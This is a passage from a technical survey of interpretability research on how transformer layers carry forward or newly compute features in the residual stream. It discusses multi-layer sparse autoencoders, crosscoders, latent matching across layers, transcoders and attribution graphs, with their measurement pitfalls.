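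The outlier coordinates described earlier have a similar effect. If 10 of a state's 1,000 coordinates are 20 times as large as the rest, a layer could replace the other 990 with unrelated values of the same size, and the cosine similarity would still be 0.80.

Subtracting the mean fixes this only if the large coordinates are the same for every token. If they vary between tokens, they can also dominate explained variance and CKA. For example, if one direction accounts for 99% of the variance and a layer doesn't change it, the linearity score is at least 0.99 whatever happens in the other directions. This also weakens the evidence from the cosine curves in Lawson and colleagues' multi-layer SAE study and the regression fits in *ReSAE*.

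The first token can distort averages over positions. Gahtan and colleagues found that at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's norm was about 310 times that of other positions. They had averaged the states within each passage before comparing layers, so this token could dominate a passage's average. Averaging could also hide changes that differ from token to token.

They therefore repeated the analysis after scaling every token's state to the same length, and again after removing the direction of greatest variance. All sixteen models then fell below the reference value, including Gemma 3 12B, which had originally been the exception. The overall pattern held, but Gemma moved from 17% above the reference to about 30% below it, so the choice of correction can affect the result more than the differences between models do.

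### Preservation and composition

In *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate attention heads that mainly preserve information from heads that combine it. They recorded the length of each head's output vector at every step as Qwen3-8B-Base generated answers to maths problems. For each pair of heads, they measured how much information the two lengths at one step gave about the two lengths at the next. Information that each head carried separately at both steps counted towards preservation, and information available only from the two heads together at both steps counted towards composition.

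Preservation-oriented heads were more common in the outer layers, and composition-oriented heads in the middle ones. This suggests that the outer layers mainly route information and the middle layers transform it. But "preservation" here means persistence across generated tokens, not across layers. The scores also use only the length of each head's output, so they can't show what a head preserved or whether an earlier layer wrote it.

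The depth profile also depends on which sub-layers the scores include. With MLPs alone, the scores shifted gradually from preservation towards composition. Adding attention produced a clearer peak in the intermediate-to-late middle layers.

Two other measurements from the same study can be compared more directly with the definitions of newness. Updates in the outer layers tended to point along the existing stream, while those in the middle layers were more often perpendicular or opposed to it. Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on the updates to recognise patterns such as ABBA, which fits both "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil". A classifier trained on one vocabulary worked best on the other when it used updates from the middle layers. Individual words were harder to identify at those depths.

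The middle layers therefore write information about the abstract pattern. But a classifier that receives only the update can't show whether the stream already contained that information or whether later layers use it.

### Small changes with large effects

From activations recorded in an unaltered model, we can measure an update's length, its direction and how much of it a chosen predictor explains. We can't determine what would have happened without the update, because every recording includes its effects. An update's size is a poor substitute for measuring those effects, as it was for reconstruction errors.

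Measuring change in a different space can even reverse the trend with depth. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) compared the inputs and outputs of attention layers after converting both into next-token probabilities. The early layers changed these probabilities little, and the deeper layers changed them more. A late update can be small relative to the stream and still noticeably change the prediction.

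In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens to follow predictions through models of up to 14 billion parameters. The task was to work out how two people were related from a story that gave a chain of family relationships. At a layer about two-thirds of the way through each model, the logit lens gave high probability to family words. In several of the larger models, correct answers appeared a few layers earlier for easy questions than for hard ones.

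The last layers then shifted probability away from family words in almost all the models. On the longest chains, Phi-4-Reasoning had the right answer on up to 50% of questions at intermediate layers but on only 10% at the last layer. Curth and colleagues think the prompt format may partly explain this.

A close approximation of a layer's update can still miss parts that matter for the model's output. *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models* (2026) approximated each layer's update with a function that treats every token separately. The approximation pointed in almost the same direction as the true update, but the part it missed often pointed more than 60 degrees away. In four Pythia models, tokens with larger approximation errors tended to have larger changes in the model's output, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.91. The correlation was only 0.32 in distilgpt2,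 a smaller version of GPT-2.

Csordás and colleagues tested directly how much layers matter by skipping them. In Llama 3.1 70B, the second-half layers mattered about as much to the current prediction as the first-half layers, even though the second-half layers made much smaller updates.

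## Following features from layer to layer

The size of an update shows how much a layer wrote, but not which features it changed. To find that out, researchers look for the same feature at several depths. Some train a single dictionary on all layers, and others train a separate dictionary for each layer and match latents across layers. Either way, they have to decide when latents at two depths count as the same feature, and that decision strongly affects how much seems to be carried forward.

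### One dictionary for every layer

Lawson and colleagues trained one SAE on the residual stream states taken after all the layers. They treated each state as a separate training example, so one token in a 12-layer model supplies 12 examples. Each latent has the same direction at every layer, so we can run the SAE on the successive states at "gave" and see at which layers a given latent is active.

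The researchers expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on. Across 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers, but within a single prompt about John and Mary, most were active at only one. Both results are possible because a latent can be active at layer 4 on one token and at layer 8 on another without staying on from layer 4 to layer 8.

To measure this, Lawson and colleagues turned the activations of latent $j$ on token $t$ into a distribution over layers:

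$$P(L = \ell \mid t, j) = \frac{z_j^{\ell}(t)}{\sum_m z_j^{m}(t)} .$$

The variance of $L$ is zero if the latent is active at only one layer and grows as the activity spreads across more layers. They then divided the average variance for a single token by the average variance after pooling all of a latent's tokens. For the latent that is active at layer 4 on half its tokens and at layer 8 on the other half, the single-token variance is 0 and the pooled variance is 4, so the ratio is 0. For a latent that is equally active at layers 4 to 8 on every token, both variances are 2, so the ratio is 1.

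The measured ratio was roughly 1 to 10%, so pooling raised the variance by a factor of 10 to 100. (The abstract gives only the upper end, "about two orders of magnitude".)

They also compared each latent's pooled variance with the variance over all latents together. This ratio ranged from 54 to 88% and broadly rose with model size. Larger models therefore use the same latent over a wider range of depths, which fits the greater similarity of their neighbouring states. However, the share of layers at which a latent was active on more than 10,000 of the 10 million tokens did not rise with model size. Both measures pool tokens, so neither shows that latents stay active across more layers at any one position.

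The single-token ratio can be small even when latents last for several layers, because variance depends on squared distances. A latent that is equally active at $m$ consecutive layers has a variance of $(m^2 - 1)/12$. If activity spreads evenly over a 24-layer model, the overall variance is about 48, and a latent with 80% of that has a pooled variance of 38. If that latent were equally active at four consecutive layers on every token, its single-token variance would be 1.25 and the ratio only 3%. The plots for the single prompt are better evidence of one-layer activity, but they cover only about eleven tokens.

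### Why latents switch off

One explanation is that the layers really replace most of what they receive. Another is that the features persist but their directions change with depth, so a latent with a fixed direction no longer matches them. Lawson and colleagues favour this "representation drift" explanation, perhaps together with the growing size of updates.

They tested for drift with the tuned lens, an earlier method that learns a linear map plus a constant for each layer. The map translates a state into the final layer's coordinates, so that the unembedding gives roughly the model's eventual prediction. If features were drifting, applying these maps before the SAE should have kept latents active across more layers. Activity on single prompts did spread out a little, but the pooled ratio fell only to between 37 and 41%, and the overall pattern stayed the same. A change of coordinates common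 to all features therefore explains only part of the result. The test can't rule out features that drift in their own ways, because each layer has a single map for all its features.

The SAE itself could also be responsible, because it keeps only the 32 strongest latents at each layer. If an inherited latent ranks 30th and the next layer writes three stronger features, the inherited one switches off even though its contribution is still in the stream. The growing norm makes this more likely, because Lawson and colleagues scaled the states to unit variance, which shrinks old contributions as the norm grows. But the shrinking is slow. At GPT2-XL's growth rate, for example, an untouched contribution takes about 16 layers to lose half its relative strength, so only latents already near the cut-off would vanish after a single layer.

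Allowing more latents to be active increased the number of layers at which each one was active, up to a point. This fits the idea that latents compete for slots, but the measure again pools tokens. A more direct test would be to check a latent's score before the cut-off at the layers where it is off. A high score would mean stronger latents had taken its slot, and a score near zero would mean the feature had disappeared or moved.

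The dictionary could also contain several copies of one feature, each for a different depth. Lawson and colleagues checked for pairs of latents with similar directions and found only slightly more than among random vectors. By comparison, many pairs had a cosine similarity around 0.5 in a test dictionary that they filled with noisy copies. Close copies are therefore rare, but this check would miss copies whose directions differ greatly.

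### Crosscoders

Lawson and colleagues first tried joining the states from all layers into one long vector, then dropped the idea because a latent would have a single activation for the whole model and could not switch on at a particular layer. Lindsey and colleagues accepted that limitation in order to let directions drift. Their crosscoder computes one set of activations from all the states $x^{\ell}$ at a position and uses it to rebuild each of them:

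$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell} W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell} + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{x}^{\ell} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell} .$$

Let $w_i^{\ell}$ be the decoder vector of latent $i$ at layer $\ell$. Apart from a coefficient on the second term, training minimises

$$\sum_{\ell} \lVert x^{\ell} - \hat{x}^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \sum_i z_i \sum_{\ell} \lVert w_i^{\ell} \rVert .$$

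The second term encourages sparsity. It sums the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors, so a latent with length 1 at each of four layers adds as much to the loss as four single-layer latents with the same length and activation. Treating the four vectors as one long vector would give a length of 2 instead of 4, and training would then favor spreading latents over many layers. With the sum, the only advantage of sharing a latent across layers is that it frees up space in the dictionary.

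A crosscoder can need far fewer latents than separate SAEs for each layer. Suppose two features are present from layer 1 to layer 5, and the MLPs in layers 3 and 4 combine them into a third, which also lasts until layer 5. Separate SAEs would need 13 latents, five for each of the first two features and three for the third, while an ideal crosscoder would need three, one for each feature.

In this example, two MLPs compute the third feature together, which Lindsey and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. Because every layer adds to the same stream, neighbouring layers behave almost like parallel branches, except that the later one can also read what the earlier one wrote. A model with more layers than a computation needs can therefore split a single step across layers. If layer 3 writes 40% of the feature and layer 4 writes the remaining 60%, the feature doesn't begin in either layer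 alone. Under the feature definition, the activation threshold would determine whether the feature is assigned to layer 3 or layer 4.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder reached a clearly lower loss, so the layers share a lot of structure. However, it needed about twice as much computation to match the SAEs' loss. The researchers published the study as a preliminary note and ask readers to treat it like results from a lab meeting.

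Most latents had their longest decoder vector at one particular layer, with shorter ones on either side. Some faded abruptly, but many kept a substantial length across most or all of the model. This pattern could come from cross-layer superposition or from one layer writing a feature and the next amplifying it, and the decoder lengths don't show which.

The directions of the decoder vectors were much more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even at layers where the vectors' norms stayed large. Some latents kept nearly the same direction across all the layers where they appeared, while at least one persisted through the whole model but changed direction rapidly. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the residual stream does not simply carry these features forward unchanged.

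Drift helps reconcile the crosscoder results with those of the multi-layer SAE. A feature that lasts for ten layers and whose direction changes steadily would be one crosscoder latent, but the multi-layer SAE would need a series of latents, each active for only a few layers. Even without drift, the results wouldn't contradict each other. A crosscoder's decoder lengths are the same for every token, so a feature that appears at layer 4 on some tokens and at layer 8 on others may look as though it is always present at both.

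This crosscoder also can't reliably show the layer at which a feature first appears, because its activations depend on every layer. Evidence from layer 15 can activate a latent that the decoder then places at layer 2. Lindsey and colleagues tried a version in which each latent reads from one layer and reconstructs only that layer and later ones, but it needed three to four times as many latents for the same performance.

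A smaller crosscoder, used to study which features a single MLP adds, reads the residual stream before the MLP and reconstructs both that state and the MLP's output. Its latents fell into three clear groups, according to whether their decoder vectors had large norms for the state before the MLP, for the output, or for both. One latent in the output-only group activated on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional". Its strongest inputs were latents for particular words of this kind in particular contexts. The MLP plausibly combines these specific features into a more general one, although Lindsey and colleagues offer the example as an anecdote.

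### Matching separate dictionaries

Researchers who already have an SAE for each layer can look for pairs of latents that are active on the same tokens. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) did this for GPT-2 small in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, using 12 SAEs with 24,576 latents each. Over 10 million tokens, they calculated the correlation between the activations of every pair of latents in neighbouring layers, about 6 billion pairs.

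A latent counted as passed through if its correlation with some latent in the next layer was at least 0.95. One latent for panic and anxiety had such a match at every step from layer 0 to layer 5. But more than half of all latents had no match in the next layer, and in the later layers the share rose to about 80%. Similar proportions had no match in the previous layer.

The correlation threshold of 0.95 is strict. Suppose a latent in one layer splits into two in the next, each active on a different half of the original's tokens and at the same strength as the original. If all three are rare, the original's correlation with each new latent is about 0.71. The original then counts as gone and the other two as new, even if the model has changed nothing. For this kind of split, a match requires one of the new latents to cover at least 90% of the original's tokens.

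The instability of SAE training has a similar effect, so much of the apparent turnover between layers could come from the dictionaries. Balcells and colleagues ruled out one such explanation, that the missing features were still in the stream but the next SAE had failed to reconstruct them. They found no sign of the features in that SAE's reconstruction error and suggest that the latents may have split or merged.

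Some new latents looked like logical combinations of earlier ones. A layer 2 latent for Estonia was active almost only when two layer 1 latents were both active, one for Baltic countries and one for place names, especially in Estonia. It looks like an AND of the two, but all three may just respond to the word "Estonia". When Balcells and colleagues ablated latents to test causation, the size of the effect was only weakly related to the correlation between latents.

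Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched latents without running any text through the model. Their method, SAE Match, pairs every latent in one layer with exactly one in another, choosing the pairing $\pi$ that minimises the total squared distance between their vectors. For the decoder vectors $w_i^{A}$ and $w_i^{B}$ of layers A and B, this is

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_i \big\lVert w_i^{A} - w_{\pi(i)}^{B} \big\rVert^2 .$$

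The SAEs used for Gemma 2 2B had about 16,000 latents each. A latent is active only above its own learned threshold, and the thresholds grow with depth, as does the norm of the residual stream. Multiplying each decoder vector by its latent's threshold before matching features across layers produced better pairs.

Balagansky and colleagues judged the matches by asking another language model whether written descriptions of the paired latents meant the same thing. When matching started from layers 10, 12 and 20, the similarity declined gradually but remained noticeable for about five layers. Almost none of the pairs before layer 10 had the same meaning.

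That failure may have come mostly from the SAEs rather than from Gemma. The average number of active latents varied between 59 and 141 in the SAEs for the first six layers, but stayed between 69 and 83 from layer 6 to layer 24. Choosing early-layer SAEs with more similar averages made the matched latents noticeably better at predicting the next state. Differences in how many latents are active in each SAE can therefore make features look less persistent than they are.

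Balagansky and colleagues also used the matches to skip a layer. They encoded the state before it, replaced each latent with its partner, and decoded the result with the later layer's SAE. From layer 10 on, the model's loss rose only a little. However, the matching did no better than passing on the earlier SAE's reconstruction without matching, so the small rise in loss may show only that neighbouring states are similar. The method is also limited because it pairs latents one to one, which gives every latent a partner, including new ones.

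### Tracing a feature to its source

Laptev and colleagues include the layer's own outputs in the comparison. They label each latent as carried over from the earlier stream, newborn in a sub-layer, or processed by a sub-layer, depending on where its direction has a close match.

In one chain of particle-physics latents in Gemma 2 2B, a layer 7 latent for particle-physics measurements had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with an MLP latent about datasets and classification, but only 0.30 with its closest match in the earlier stream, a latent about detecting dark matter. Laptev and colleagues describe the layer 7 latent as processed, meaning that the MLP added a theme to an existing feature. Under a slightly stricter definition of a close match, it would be newborn.

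They checked the method on 5,000 tokens from four datasets, including web text, children's stories and Python code. For every active latent, they recorded which of its closest matches were active on the same token. In the first six layers, many latents had no active match or had one only in the earlier stream. After layer 18, fewer latents had an active match only in the MLP, and more had one only in the earlier stream, which suggests that the late layers introduce fewer new features.

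Over all layers, the largest group of latents in Gemma had no active match. A latent's source also changed from token to token, even though its direction never changes. For example, 45% of the latents that came only from attention on some tokens came from both attention and the earlier stream on others.

Attention was rarely a source of features in Gemma, but it was a source much more often when Laptev and colleagues repeated the analysis on Llama 3.1 8B with another group's SAEs. They suspect their own attention SAEs for Gemma were poorly trained.

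They also tested whether the matched latents caused the later ones to activate. At layers 6, 12 and 18, they subtracted a matched latent's contribution and checked whether the later latent switched off. Removing the closest match worked better than removing a random one of the five closest, so direction contains some causal information. But in most cases they had to remove all the matches to switch the later latent off. Even then, it was often about as likely to stay active, with no identifiable source, as to switch off. They take this as evidence that the method misses some causes.

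### Strong effects between different directions

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) studied how many causes a comparison of directions misses. They built what they call a transition atlas for layer 8 of Pythia-160M. Each entry is a triple of a latent $s$ in the stream after layer 7, a latent $u$ in the output of layer 8's MLP, and a target latent $t$ in the stream after layer 8.

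They ranked triples with a score that measures whether $s$ and $u$ together predict more of $t$ than each does separately:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[t \mid s, u] - \mathbb{E}[t \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[t \mid u] + \mathbb{E}[t]}{\mathrm{std}(t)} .$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[t \mid s,u]$ is the average activation of the target on tokens where both $s$ and $u$ are active. The score is zero if $s$ and $u$ occur independently and each adds a fixed amount to $t$.

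A run over 20 million tokens produced 199 million candidate triples, which filtering reduced to 262,735. For each of these, Droste and colleagues took tokens on which $s$ and $u$ were both active, subtracted the contribution of $u$ from the MLP output, and ran the target's SAE on the altered stream. They called the effect strong if the target's average activation changed by at least two of its standard deviations. The effect was strong for 38,125 triples, or 14.5%.

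In 88.0% of the strong triples, the target's direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with both $s$ and $u$. In 62.1%, both similarities were below 0.4. A search for similar directions would therefore have missed most of the strong effects. However, when $u$ and $t$ had a similarity of at least 0.7, 70.2% of the effects were strong.

A preliminary check on layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B gave a weaker result. Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-scoring of 231,198 triples, and 12,139 of those tested had strong effects. Both similarities were below 0.7 in 53.6% of the strong triples and below 0.4 in 18.9%. Ranking triples by the similarity of $u$ and $t$ recovered 68.2% of the strong effects, compared with 13.8% for the similarity of $s$ and $t$. In Gemma, then, the direction of an MLP latent predicted what it affected fairly well, but the direction of an earlier latent did so poorly.

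A "strong" change can be small, because a latent that is zero on most tokens has a small standard deviation. In the Pythia dictionaries, 100 of 33,024 latents are active at a time, so the average latent is active on 0.3% of tokens. If it always has the same strength when active, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 5.5% of that strength, and a change of 11% of that strength counts as strong. The 38,125 triples also aren't independent findings, because the same $u$ and $t$ can appear with many different $s$.

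Droste and colleagues interpret the low similarities as a sign that the earlier state and the MLP's output act together. In a separate test, removing $s$ strongly changed $u$ in 91.9% of the highest-ranked pairs, so the MLP's output does depend on earlier features. But interference could also produce some of the low-similarity effects, because the target's SAE reads the stream immediately after the MLP writes to it. An MLP latent with an activation of 20 and an overlap of 0.3 with the target's encoder weights changes the target's score by 6. Some of these transitions may therefore involve no computation linking the two features.

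### When a matching direction means inheritance

The atlas tests what happens when an MLP latent is removed. Most of its strong triples have no similar earlier direction that would suggest inheritance, so it doesn't show that 88% of features labelled as inherited are new. The more relevant triples are those whose target closely matches $s$ but not $u$. Subtracting the published counts gives 2,321 such triples with strong effects in Pythia. Their directions suggest that the target is inherited, yet removing the MLP latent changed the target's activation by at least two standard deviations.

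A matching direction shows that the model can represent a similar feature at both depths. But on a particular token, the layer may have strengthened the feature, or written it when the earlier stream did not contain it. Comparing directions could also mislabel an inherited feature as new, since the crosscoder results suggest that a feature can persist while its direction changes.

Activations on the same token are better evidence of a feature's origin than matching directions. Droste and colleagues ran the layer 8 SAE on the stream with and without the MLP's output. If a latent's activation is 3 in both cases, the MLP added nothing to it, and the feature came from attention or an earlier layer. If the activation is 3 with the output and 1 without it, the MLP wrote part of the feature and the rest was already in the stream, even if the latent's direction closely matches one from the layer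 before.

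## Dictionaries trained on what a layer writes

Researchers can train a dictionary only on what a sub-layer writes, instead of running an SAE on the stream with and without an MLP's output. This approach follows the addition definition, and the dictionary does not have to reconstruct the rest of the stream.

### Attention outputs

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* trains each SAE on the outputs of all the heads in a layer, joined end to end before $W_O$ maps them into the stream. For GPT-2 small, this gives 12 vectors of 64 numbers, or 768 in total. Each latent's decoder vector then has one slice per head, and the length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the latent. If $d_{i,h}$ is the slice of latent $i$ for head $h$, the head's share is

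$$\frac{\lVert d_{i,h} \rVert}{\sum_{h'} \lVert d_{i,h'} \rVert} .$$

If a latent's slice has length 3 for one head, 1 for a second, and 0 for the others, 75% of its direction comes from the first head.

For a given token, the latent's score before the ReLU is a sum with one term per head. Each head's output is a weighted sum over positions, so the score can also be split by position. This is how the researchers traced the latent in the "Dave" example back to "is". If they hold the attention weights and normalisation fixed, they can continue tracing back through earlier attention layers. They have to stop at MLPs, because an MLP's output can't be divided into contributions from each of its inputs.

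One latent in an SAE trained on attention outputs is active on the second "black" in a text that has already mentioned a blackboard, and it predicts "board". The information is new at that position, but attention copied it from earlier in the text. In GPT-2 small, these SAEs had 3 to 21 active latents on average and recovered 76 to 99% of the loss increase caused by zeroing the layer's attention output.

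Different attention layers may also handle the same information. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained SAEs on the value vectors (each head's $W_V x_j$) of layers 4 and 10 in an 18-layer model (*Progress on Attention*, preliminary notes from Anthropic). A single SAE for both layers needed about half as many active latents as two separate SAEs with the same error. The researchers chose these layers because they had the clearest induction heads, so the overlap may be larger than usual.

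### Why MLP outputs are harder to trace

An SAE trained on an MLP's output shows what the MLP wrote, but not which inherited features caused it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a latent for Polish surnames before an MLP. If removing that latent on one text switches off a latent after the MLP, we still don't know whether Polish surnames always activate the second latent, or whether English surnames would activate it too.

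Gradients have the same limitation. The usual estimate of how much an earlier latent $z$ contributes to a later latent $z'$ is $z \, \partial z' / \partial z$. This derivative includes the derivative of the MLP, which varies with the input, so the estimate applies only to the input it was computed on.

### Transcoders

A transcoder avoids this problem by learning to predict the MLP's output from its input. It reads the state $x$ before the MLP, computes sparse latents, and predicts the output $m$:

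$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat m = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

Training minimises $\lVert m - \hat m \rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the sum of the latent activations. To use the transcoder in place of the MLP, we add its prediction to the stream:

$$x' = x + W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

Because the $x$ in this equation is the actual state, not a reconstruction, a feature that the MLP does not change passes through intact and needs no latent. In the earlier crosscoder example, separate SAEs needed 13 latents to describe three features over five layers. If the first layer's MLP wrote the first two features, transcoders would need four latents, one for each of those features and one in each of the two layers that write the third.

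Transcoders also make it easy to connect latents in different layers. On the same token, and with the normalisation scale held fixed, latent $i$ in layer 3 adds

$$z_i \left( w_i^{\mathrm{dec}} \cdot w_j^{\mathrm{enc}} \right)$$

directly to the score of latent $j$ in layer 10. The dot product is a virtual weight, like those between neurons, and it is the same for every input. Replacing the decoder vector with a token's embedding gives that token's direct effect on the latent. For one first-layer latent in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "kowski" and "chenko", which suggests a latent for Polish and other European surnames.

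Dunefsky and colleagues tested the method by interpreting latents without looking at the texts that activated them. One layer 8 latent had strong connections from latents for semicolons, surnames, years and opening brackets. The researchers guessed that it was active on semicolons between citations, and confirmed this when they checked the texts.

In GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, transcoders matched or outperformed SAEs trained on MLP outputs in the trade-off between sparsity and the model's loss. The comparison may have favoured transcoders, because the researchers chose the learning rate using only transcoders. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports comparable or modestly better results for transcoders in all six comparisons on an image-generation model.

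### A linear skip term

If an MLP relays or rescales many features at once, a transcoder with 32 active latents can't keep up. For any given set of active latents, its output can vary along at most 32 directions. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore added a matrix that acts directly on the input:

$$\hat m = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}) + W_{\mathrm{skip}}\, x + b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

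They believe this leaves the latents free to learn features instead of the linear part of the MLP's computation. In Pythia-160m with 32 active latents, replacing an MLP with a plain transcoder raised the loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the 1.10% for an SAE on the MLP's output. With the skip term, the increase was 0.73%. In Gemma 2 2B, the skip transcoder raised the loss by 0.53%, compared with 1.60% for an SAE.

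Transcoder latents were also easier to describe than SAE latents. Paulo and colleagues gave a language model a written description of each latent and asked it to identify the texts that activated the latent. For latents from Pythia-160m, the language model's accuracy was 70% with SAEs, 79% with plain transcoders and 81% with skip transcoders.

Adding the original state to a skip transcoder's prediction gives

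$$x' \approx (I + W_{\mathrm{skip}})\, x + W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\, x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}) + b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

This resembles the prediction definition, in which the fitted matrix was $A = I + B$. The linear term could count as carried forward and the sparse term as new. But a regression assigns everything it can to the matrix, including two-thirds of the variance of "A and B" when features A and B are each active half the time. A skip transcoder learns both terms together, so it can represent "A and B" entirely with one latent. Its training doesn't guarantee this, though, and it might split a single write between the matrix and several latents. The matrix is also hard to interpret, and Paulo and colleagues left its analysis to future work.

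### One latent for several layers

Paulo and colleagues recommend transcoders partly because they expect SAEs on neighbouring MLPs to learn different features, unlike SAEs on neighbouring stream states. They cite the SAE Match study for this. However, neighbouring MLPs sometimes write the same feature. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how a model completes "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, they found a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen latents, each activating the next.

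Their cross-layer transcoder replaces such a chain with latents at a single layer. Each latent reads from the stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for the MLP at that layer and every later one. If $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of the latents at layer $\ell$, the predicted MLP output is

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell,\mathrm{mid}}\big), \qquad \hat m^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'} .$$

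JumpReLU sets a latent's score to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. In the Copenhagen example, the chain collapsed to latents at layer 1. In the three-feature example, the third feature now needs only one latent, so the total drops from four to three.

The sum also divides each MLP's output into two parts. The terms with $\ell' < \ell$ come from latents active at earlier layers, and the term with $\ell' = \ell$ comes from latents that read the current state. The first part could loosely be called inherited and the second part new.

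### Attribution graphs and their errors

Ameisen and colleagues draw an attribution graph to explain one prediction. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents and the possible next tokens. The value of an edge from one latent to another is the first latent's activation multiplied by the virtual weights between them, including paths through attention. If attention weights and normalisation are held fixed, the edges into a latent add up to its score, so we can see how much each earlier latent contributed.

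The graph also needs error nodes, one for each layer and position, which contain the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder missed. With these nodes included, the graph reproduces the model's output exactly. But an error node has no incoming edges, so its contents seem to start at that layer, even if the MLP was repeating something from an earlier one. When a request to write malware was spelled with scrambled words, almost all the nodes on those words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

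Their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, of which 88 were active on an average token, and a normalised reconstruction error of 11.5%. A transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million latents, 235 of them active, had an error of 21.7%. When they replaced all the MLPs with the 18-layer transcoder and didn't add the errors back, the model's most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of prompts. The test was fairly demanding because they had left out prompts on which the model was more than 80% confident.

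Another gap is that the graphs treat attention weights as fixed and don't explain them. In one graph for a multiple-choice question, the model answers "B" because it attended to "B", but the graph doesn't show how it identified the correct answer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds explanations of the attention weights to the graphs.

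### Fewer latents, better reconstructions

Training a cross-layer transcoder involves deciding how many latents should be active at each layer. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, set one limit for all layers together. For each token, they rank the latents from all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base and keep the 360 with the highest scores. Their comparison, on models with 32,768 latents per layer, used these versions:

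| Version | Active latents | Unexplained variance | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 |
| TopK with 10 latents in every layer | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 |
| TopK with one limit for all layers | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 |

The replacement score is the share of influence on the predicted token that comes from the prompt without involving an error node. JumpReLU has the second-highest score despite having the worst reconstruction. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active latents, which provide more paths through the graph. The score therefore depends partly on how many latents are active, so it is most useful for comparing versions with the same limit on active latents.

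The shared limit moved latents to the middle layers, which are hardest to reconstruct. Layer 16 had 14.4 active latents on average, and the last layer had 0.9. Latents from earlier layers also account for part of the last MLP's output, so the low count there doesn't mean that this MLP writes almost nothing new. In the last nine layers, reconstruction was slightly worse than with ten latents per layer.

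A preliminary variant, *sparsely connected cross layer transcoders*, instead limits how many earlier latents each latent can depend on. This gives simpler graphs, but reconstruction error rises as the number of connections falls.

### When a latent skips a step

A cross-layer transcoder can also make newly computed information look carried forward. Suppose the first MLP computes B from A, and the second computes C from B. A first-layer latent that reads A could write B to the first MLP's output and C to the second's. The reconstruction would be perfect, but the graph would show C coming directly from A, and the second MLP would seem to compute nothing new.

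*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this kind of shortcut in a toy model of Boolean logic whose real steps are known. It also reports preliminary evidence from language models, where per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes led to very different explanations of the same behaviour.

The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts. Ameisen and colleagues base it on the norm of a latent's concatenated decoder vectors, which favours latents that write to many layers. The crosscoder penalty avoids this by adding up the norms of the separate vectors. TopK limits the number of active latents, however many layers each one writes to.

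As with the prediction definition, what counts as new depends on how powerful the predictor is. A cross-layer transcoder uses nonlinear latents from earlier layers to predict later outputs, so it can predict some results before the model has computed them. The terms with $\ell' < \ell$ may therefore include results that the later MLP computed.

High reconstruction accuracy can't rule this out, so researchers also need to test the graph by changing the model. Ameisen and colleagues found that a graph's estimate of one latent's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first latent. They also made the same changes in the graph's version of the model and in the original, then compared the effects. These had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Graphs are therefore more reliable for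 short chains than for long ones.

### Old features in an update

Even an accurate transcoder doesn't isolate new information. Its skip path separates out only what the MLP left alone, and the MLP may also write about features that were already in the stream. Let $\phi$, $\psi$ and $\chi$ be perpendicular feature directions. A transcoder could represent four different operations as follows:

| What the MLP does | What the latent reads | What it writes |
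|---|---|---|
| Erases $\phi$ | $\phi$ | $-\phi$ |
| Strengthens $\phi$ | $\phi$ | $\phi$ |
| Writes $\phi$ when $\psi$ is active | $\psi$ | $\phi$ |
| Computes $\chi$ from $\phi$ and $\psi$ | $\phi + \psi$ | $\chi$ |

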